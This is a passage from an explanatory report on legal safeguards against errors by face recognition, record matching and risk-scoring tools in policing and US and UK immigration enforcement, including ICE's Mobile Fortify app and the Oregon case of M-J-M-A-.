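European Union law relies more on human review than on corroboration. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. National or EU law can authorize exceptions, but it must give the person at least the right to human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data, need further safeguards. EU countries had to adopt the directive into national law by May 2018.

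The word "solely" creates the same loophole as "sole basis" does in American law. If an officer glances at a match and approves an arrest, the police can argue that a person made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed a similar loophole in 2023, in a case about credit scores under the General Data Protection Regulation. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a face match that officers almost always follow, but the case did not concern the police directive.

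The Court had been more demanding about police data in June 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains*. The case concerned a directive under which governments compare airline passengers' booking data with police databases and with profiles of suspicious travel. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that at least five in six of the passengers identified by automated matching had been matched wrongly. Before review, the odds that a match was right were therefore no better than 1 to 5. If wrongly detaining someone is ten times as bad as wrongly letting someone go, police would need further evidence that raises those odds at least 50-fold before detaining anyone.

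The Court required a person to review every match individually, using clear criteria. If the review doesn't produce reasonable suspicion, the office that screens the data may not pass the match to the police. When the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must give priority to the reviewer. The Court also prohibited self-learning systems that change the screening criteria without human review, partly because such systems could make it impossible to explain why a passenger was flagged. A court that later hears a challenge must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence.

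These requirements are stronger than a right to ask for human intervention, because the review happens before police act and the passenger doesn't have to request it. But the review still depends on what information the reviewer can see. A reviewer who only rechecks the name and date of birth can't distinguish between two passengers who share both.

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, when a system identifies someone at a distance by their face or other biometric features, nobody may act on the identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each reviewer accepts 21 percent of false matches, as untrained people did in one experiment described earlier, two reviewers would both accept about 4 percent, provided their mistakes were unrelated. But the same lookalike tends to fool both, so the true figure is probably between 4 and 21 percent. A second reviewer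 makes the comparison more reliable but adds no independent evidence that the match is correct, because both reviewers are looking at the same faces.

The two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception covers the fields in which a wrong match is most likely to lead to detention. Governments that use it should have to replace the second reviewer with a check of independent evidence.

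Article 26 of the Act also forbids police from basing a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on a face search of recorded images. Neither rule applies yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The new date for police biometrics is December 2, 2027. The Act's restrictions on live face recognition by police, including a ban on adverse decisions based solely on a live match, have applied since February 2025.

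### The argument for a ban

Some critics think that no rule of evidence will be enough. Sidney Thaxter of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, quoted in ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio Files Amicus Brief Raising Concerns About Use Facial Recognition Technology*, says that the technology "has no place in the justice system". The case for a ban can be set out in four premises:

1. Face searches will keep producing innocent lookalikes, and police will keep arresting some of them whatever the rules say.
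2. The harm falls unequally, with Black people bearing much of it.
3. Even a perfectly accurate system would let the state identify anyone in public, which would discourage protest and other lawful activity.
4. Police can solve most of the same crimes by other means, so a ban would cost too little to outweigh these harms.

Supporters of regulated use answer the claim about police conduct by pointing to steps officers skipped. Henry Perritt, a law professor, says police can follow up a match by taking fingerprints or DNA samples and checking who had the opportunity, means and motive. Advocates of a ban can reply that police already had such instructions and ignored them. This reply is strong against vague "lead only" policies but weaker against Detroit's rules, because a court can enforce them.

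On unequal harm, defenders of the technology can point to newer algorithms with smaller differences between groups. They can also argue that a ban might replace some false matches with false identifications by witnesses. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to more than half of the wrongful convictions that the Innocence Project has recorded as overturned by DNA evidence, and witnesses are worse at recognizing people of other races. But a database search can bring millions of strangers under suspicion, which a witness to a local robbery can't do.

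Better accuracy does not address the worry about surveillance, and makes it worse if police can then identify more people. Perritt sees "a good bit of hysteria" in comparisons with China, given that databases already contain pictures of half the American population. This is a poor reply because critics object partly to the size of those databases. A better reply is that legislators could prohibit scanning crowds but allow police to search for the face of one person who appears to have committed a serious crime.

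The harm a ban would do depends on the crime. For a stolen phone, it would be small. But if a stranger commits a rape and camera footage is the only lead, a face search may be the only way to find a suspect, and failing to identify the attacker could lead to further attacks. The case for a complete ban is weakest for crimes like this. A ban for minor offenses is easier to support, because even a short wrongful detention can do more harm than the crime.

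Bans also face compliance problems. In 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban police use of facial recognition, but the Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers there and in Austin, Texas, had asked neighboring forces to run searches for them. A ban is still easier to enforce in one respect than a rule about evidence, because a court needs to establish only that a search took place, not judge whether the follow-up was good enough.

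People disagree about whether police will obey better rules, but data from Detroit could help test this. The city could publish how many arrests have begun with a face search since the settlement, what independent evidence police had before each one, and how many of the people arrested turned out to be innocent. If officers there still arrest people without independent evidence while under court supervision, there will be little reason to expect better from unsupervised departments.

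## Face scans, risk scores and record matching in immigration enforcement

A court enforces Detroit's rules, and a defendant there has a lawyer who can point out when police break them. People arrested by US immigration officers have fewer protections. The officers can use administrative warrants, which are signed by other immigration officials rather than judges. The government doesn't provide a lawyer for someone who can't afford one. Under the Supreme Court's *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), immigration judges can usually consider evidence from an unlawful arrest. In a procedure called expedited removal, an officer can order a deportation without a hearing before a judge.

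Immigration agents use face recognition in difficult conditions. They photograph people in the street, search a very large gallery of photos and decide within minutes whether to detain someone whom the government may then deport.

### How Mobile Fortify works

ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency, have used the phone app Mobile Fortify since May 2025. ICE told its officers to use it on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. A privacy document summarized there and the department's inventory entry, DHS's *Mobile Fortify*, describe the steps:

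1. An agent points the phone at a person's face. The person has no right to refuse, and the government keeps the photograph for 15 years even if it matches nobody.
2. The app sends the photograph to CBP, which runs matching software from the company NEC. ICE did not train, test or evaluate this software.
3. CBP's Traveler Verification Service compares the face with government records.
4. If it finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints, which CBP compares with the government's largest biometric database.
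5. The app displays any possible matches. The agent can see a name, date of birth, nationality and immigration file number, and whether an immigration judge has ordered that person's deportation, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*.

In this sequence, fingerprints help agents identify someone the face search missed, but they don't catch cases where the face search returns the wrong person. ICE could prevent many false positives by also requiring fingerprints whenever the face search returns a match, since the agent is already holding a device that can take them.

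The matching service has a much easier task at airports, where it usually compares a traveler looking into a camera with a small gallery of people booked on the flight. Mobile Fortify searches about 200 million images. With a false match rate of one in a million comparisons, each search would produce about 200 false matches, compared with ten in the earlier example of 10 million faces. CBP may well use a much stricter threshold, but the ICE inventory entry includes neither a threshold nor an error rate.

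ICE had used the app in the field 100,000 times by February 2026, according to WIRED's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* (2026). If one scan in 200 named the wrong person, agents would have received 500 wrong names.

### Two scans of one woman in Oregon

On October 30, 2025, ICE arrested more than 30 farmworkers around Woodburn, Oregon. One of them, identified in court papers as M-J-M-A-, became the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit in which agents had to explain under oath how they had used the app.

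Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes an operation in which agents watched an apartment complex that one of them had called "target rich" and checked license plates there at random. They saw a man get into a white van whose registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming that the driver was the owner.

During the arrests, an officer photographed M-J-M-A- and searched for her face in a facial recognition app. The app returned a "similar person", but the officer wasn't sure it was her. When the officer tried a second photograph, the app returned someone else. Both names were wrong, according to 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*.

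WIRED reports that the woman was in handcuffs and looking down, so the officer moved her to take the first picture. Agents then called out the name the app had returned to see whether she would react, and she didn't. The officer testified that the app showed no confidence level and that she had to compare the facial features herself. When asked what had justified the arrest, the officer said that there was a possible match, that the woman spoke Spanish and that she was with other people who seemed to be noncitizens.

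When two photographs of one person return two different people, at least one result is wrong, so the officer had good reason to disregard both. The other reasons for suspecting unlawful status added little. Woodburn is a majority-Latino town, so many lawful residents speak Spanish. If 90 percent of residents without lawful status speak Spanish and 50 percent of everyone else does, hearing it multiplies the odds of unlawful status by only 1.8.

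The judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, wrote that nothing short of fingerprinting would have made her identity certain. But he ruled against ICE mainly because he found that immigration officers in Oregon were not assessing the risk of escape for each person they arrested without a warrant. Officers may make such an arrest only if they have reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before they can get a warrant, so even a correct match would not have made an arrest lawful without that assessment.

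In body-camera footage of the raid, agents restrain workers and then scan a face. One agent then says that "Mobile Fortify couldn't find him", according to Truthout's *Newly Released Footage Highlights ICE's Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. A scan at that stage is too late to prevent a mistaken arrest, but it could shorten one if agents treated a failed search as a reason to let someone go.

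ICE moved M-J-M-A- to a detention center in Washington State the same day. Her lawyers filed a petition that day, and ICE released her within five days. Lawyers reached only five of the people arrested in the raid. All five were free by mid-December, after their detentions were declared unlawful, according to OPB's *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful* (2025). Those five may have had stronger cases than the others, but the others had far less chance to show how strong their cases were.

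### "Definitive" results and "possible matches"

According to 404 Media, ICE has told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. The department's own inventory entry describes the app's results as "possible matches".

The inventory's description is the accurate one because even a correct match can lead to a faulty record. If the match and the record are each right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both are right only about 90 percent of the time. That is below the 98 percent probability officials need to deport someone in the earlier example, where a wrongful deportation is 50 times as bad as a miss.

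A birth certificate should change an officer's mind even when the match is fairly strong. Suppose the app is right 90 percent of the time and everyone it gets wrong is a citizen. Half of those citizens can produce an American birth certificate, and 2 percent of noncitizens can produce a convincing fake. Once the person shows a certificate, the probability that the app is right falls from 90 to about 26 percent. An officer who ignores the certificate makes the same mistake as the officer in Reno who treated Jason Killinger's genuine license as a sign of fraud.

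### Local police, the courts and Congress

In November 2025 CBP launched a related app, Mobile Identify, for local police whose departments have agreed to help enforce immigration law. After a scan, the app displays an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go. An officer who sees only that instruction can't judge whether the match is reliable.

Cox (2026) reports in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE plans to give a face recognition app to potentially more than a thousand local agencies. The app would search hundreds of millions of images. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, it is unclear how ICE would train local officers, whether anyone could audit their searches, and how a person could challenge a wrong match. Local police stop far more people than ICE does, often for traffic offenses. If they scan many people who have no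 connection to immigration enforcement, a larger share of the matches will be wrong, because the base rate of true matches will be lower.

The Oregon case shows how slowly courts can correct such practices. In February 2026 Judge Kasubhai ordered ICE to stop making warrantless arrests in the state unless the arresting agent first decides that the particular person is likely to escape. The government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. In June the judge let the case proceed on behalf of everyone affected. OPB's *Federal judge to decide if ICE violated court order over warrantless arrests* (2026) reports that an ICE officer admitted at a September hearing to writing false information in an arrest report. By early November the judge had found ICE was not complying with the order, according to Adame's *Judge cites Eugene detainee's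 testimony in finding ICE not compliant* (2026).

Other cases are also under way:

- In October 2026 a federal judge in Los Angeles partly granted a request to restrict immigration stops. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Amended Order Granting in Part Stop/Arrest Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) holds that agents need reasonable suspicion "particular to that person" before they detain anyone.
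- Illinois and Chicago have sued the Department of Homeland Security over its use of Mobile Fortify, according to Just Futures Law (2026), a legal advocacy group.
- Two more federal appeals courts ruled in July 2026 that the government can't deny a bond hearing to everyone it arrests inside the country. They joined four others, according to Law360's *2 More Circuits Reject No-Bond Rule For Interior ICE Arrests*.

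The bond rulings may help a wrongly matched person more than a ruling about the software would, because a bond hearing is often that person's first chance to tell a judge about the mistake.

Members of Congress have proposed two bills with stricter limits, but neither has become law. Representative Bennie Thompson's bill would confine the app to ports of entry. The ICE Out of Our Faces Act, from Senator Edward Markey and others, would ban ICE and CBP from using face recognition.

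### What happened to the federal safeguards

In September 2023, a Department of Homeland Security directive prohibited officials from using a face recognition match as the sole basis for law enforcement or civil enforcement action, and required a person to review possible matches before anyone acted on them. The directive has since disappeared from the department's website. WIRED found that the department removed department-wide limits on face recognition and dismantled central privacy reviews before it approved Mobile Fortify.

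Even if it was in force, the directive might not have protected the woman in Oregon. The officer gave three reasons for the arrest and could have argued that the match was not the sole basis. The directive had the same loophole as the state laws that let police add a weak lineup to a match.

The White House budget office imposes a second set of duties. An agency that uses a high-impact AI system must test it before deployment, assess and monitor its effects, train its users, and provide a fail-safe and a way to appeal. If a system did not meet these requirements by April 3, 2026, the agency had to safely stop using it.

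The January 2026 inventory listed Mobile Fortify as deployed and high-impact. It also listed the testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, training, fail-safe and appeal process as "in-progress", eight months after agents started using the app. People scanned in those months therefore had no established way to appeal a wrong result.

The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. The update generally filled in the missing sections for high-impact systems, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, asked what had happened with those systems between April and July. A completed entry is weak evidence that a system is safe unless the department publishes the test results.

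Agencies can also avoid the duties by reclassifying a system. The department had said that ICE's license plate reader tool became operational in September 2025, but ICE later moved it back to "pilot" status and deleted the section on safeguards. Pilot status can exempt a system if the pilot is small and short. CBP reclassified an identity app for travelers as not high-impact without giving a reason, and removed the risk information it had already published.

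The inventories may also omit systems. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) cites internal records showing that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. Mackler proposes independent audits because the department currently decides which systems are too sensitive to disclose.

### ELITE and the addresses it supplies

Agents at Woodburn also used ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from government records and puts people on a map. Each address has a confidence score, according to *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026). A high score means the person probably lives there, but it doesn't show whether the government is allowed to deport them.

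The department exempted ELITE from the rules for high-impact systems on the grounds that it produces only addresses. The Oregon testimony makes the exemption hard to defend. An officer compared the tool to Google Maps and said that it marked people with an "immigration nexus". That could mean any past contact with the immigration authorities, even by people who had since become citizens. The judge also cited testimony that the tool's leads were generally "not accurate".

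The officers at Woodburn went on to check plates and stop a van without knowing who was driving. One agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. With such a target, a team sent to the wrong place has a reason to arrest whoever is there. This weakens one possible defense of the exemption, that ELITE only suggests where to look and officers still decide whom to arrest.

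### Risk scores for supervision and detention

ICE used the Hurricane Score from 2019 until it retired the tool in 2026. The software rated people from one to five according to how likely they were to abscond while living in the community during their immigration cases. Officers could consider the rating, along with other factors, when deciding how closely to supervise someone.

Mackler points out that the software factored in how closely ICE was already monitoring a person. If an officer put someone on stricter monitoring out of caution, the person's score could rise even if their behavior hadn't changed, and the higher score could then justify still stricter monitoring. To avoid this, developers could have left out the monitoring level or tested how the score changed when only that level changed. ICE gave no public explanation for retiring the tool.

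A separate tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, helps ICE decide whether to detain people after an arrest. It could originally recommend release. In 2017 ICE changed it so it could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor, Reuters reported in 2018.

In terms of the earlier cost rule, ICE removed the option to clear someone. The best outcome the tool could now produce for anyone was a referral, however low their estimated risk.

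The New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, who sued over the practice, reported that before mid-2017 ICE's New York office released about 47 percent of people classed as low-risk, and afterwards about 3 percent. Detention policy became stricter at the same time, so the software change may not explain much of the fall. But the changed tool could not recommend release at any risk level, so ICE could no longer describe it as a neutral estimate of risk.

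### Citizenship checks that flag citizens

Record matching can fail even when the software finds the right person. The United States has no complete register of its citizens. Someone born abroad can become a citizen automatically as a child when a parent naturalizes, and immigration databases may have no record of it. A search then returns a foreign birthplace and no proof of citizenship, the same result as for many people who are in the country unlawfully.

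In *Gonzalez v. ICE*, a federal court in California examined detainers, which are requests that a jail hold someone for ICE to collect. ICE had issued many of them after database searches alone, including one for Gerardo Gonzalez, a U.S. citizen born in California. One ICE center issued 12,797 detainers between May 2015 and February 2016. ICE lifted 771 of these because the person was not deportable, including 42 for U.S. citizens.

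That is an error rate of at least 6 percent, because ICE could not lift detainers for mistakes it never discovered. In 2019 the trial judge prohibited detainers based solely on these databases. An appeals court overturned the order a year later and told him to examine more closely how reliable the databases were for this purpose.

Similar errors also occur outside detainers. In 2026 ProPublica and the Texas Tribune reported that SAVE, a federal tool that states use to check the citizenship of registered voters, had flagged citizens as possible noncitizens. A mistaken flag on a voter list does less harm than a night in a cell, but the harm increases if officials pass the flag to immigration investigators without checking it.

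### The British English-test affair

Voice matching contributed to thousands of foreign students in Britain losing their visas. Footage from a 2014 BBC investigation showed organized cheating, including the use of stand-ins, in an English test that many foreign students took to get a visa. ETS, the American company that ran the test, used voice recognition software to look for the same voice in tests taken under different names. Two trained listeners then checked the software's matches.

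In 2019 the National Audit Office, which examines government spending, investigated and reported that ETS had classed about 34,000 of some 58,000 tests as invalid and about 22,000 more as questionable. The Home Office canceled visas based on these results, although it lacked the expertise to check them. By 2019 it had forcibly removed about 2,500 people, and about 7,200 more had left after it told them of the accusation.

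How many of them were innocent is still disputed. An expert witness for the government estimated that after the human check, far fewer than 1 percent of honest tests would have been wrongly flagged. Even at 1 percent, and even if every test not classed as invalid was honest, about 250 students would have been wrongly accused. But about 3,600 of 12,500 appeals had succeeded by 2019. Some students won on other grounds, such as their right to family life, so the successful appeals aren't a count of errors either.

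The expert's estimate also covers only one kind of mistake. Many of the test centers were corrupt. If a center stored a stand-in's recording under an honest student's name, the software could correctly recognize the stand-in's voice and the student would still be innocent. Better voice matching could not fix that, so investigators would have needed evidence about how the center handled its recordings or where the student was on the day of the test.

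Tribunals disagreed about the evidence. In 2016, one found that it had "multiple frailties" and ruled for two students. In 2022, another found it strong enough that an accused student had to answer it. Even if the 2022 tribunal was right, the government had removed people years earlier, before courts had properly tested the evidence.

### Why a wrongful deportation is hard to undo

A jail can release a wrongly arrested person within hours of discovering the mistake, but a wrongly deported person needs permission to travel, money for the journey and often a lawyer in the country that deported them before they can return. They may also have lost their job and home, or be in danger where they are.

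In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the US Supreme Court reasoned that deportation isn't always irreparable, because people who later win their cases can come back. The justices relied on the government's assurance that it helped such people return. In 2012 the government admitted to the Court that this assurance had been inaccurate.

Even an admitted mistake can take months to correct. In March 2025 the United States deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador despite a judge's order forbidding it, and officials acknowledged an administrative error. The Supreme Court told the government in April to facilitate his release from prison there, and he returned in June. AI is not known to have caused that error, but someone deported because of a false match would probably get less attention from courts and the press, and might wait much longer to return.

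An appeal from abroad is a poor substitute for one before removal. Britain at first required many of the accused students to leave before they could appeal. In 2017 the Court of Appeal ruled that an appeal from abroad was not an effective remedy for them, because their cases depended on whether a judge believed their testimony and they usually had no practical way to give it from outside the country.

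**A fingerprint check** would be the quickest remedy for mistaken identity. The agency would compare the person's prints with those in the file the app had returned, instead of searching a whole database. Suppose 90 of 100 matches are right, and the check confirms 98 percent of right matches but only one in 1,000 wrong ones. It would then confirm about 88 right matches and 0.01 wrong ones. The check could have ruled out both names for M-J-M-A- on the spot if both files contained prints. It would not help a naturalized citizen whose prints correctly match an old immigration file.

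**A pause before removal** would give people time to find documents and a lawyer, but it can also do harm if they spend it in detention. Suppose the government is about to deport 1,000 people, 20 of them by mistake, and a 14-day pause would let ten of the 20 prove it. If a wrongful deportation is as bad as three years in jail, the pause prevents harm equal to about 11,000 days in jail, but detaining all 1,000 people for another 14 days adds 14,000 days of detention. If only the 100 people who dispute their identity or status have to wait, the added detention falls to 1,400 days, and the pause is clearly worthwhile. Letting them wait at home would do even less harm.

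**An appeal before removal** is the only one of the three that can correct a false record as well as a false match. The person would need to see the match, the photograph and the record behind it, and someone outside the enforcement team would have to decide the appeal. The required standard of proof, clear and convincing evidence, protects people only if someone applies it to that record before they are removed.

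The government's main objection to such checks is that delay costs money and lets some people abscond. This is a good reason to keep the checks short and start with fingerprints, which take minutes, but a weak reason to skip them, because the government may never manage to bring back someone it deported by mistake.
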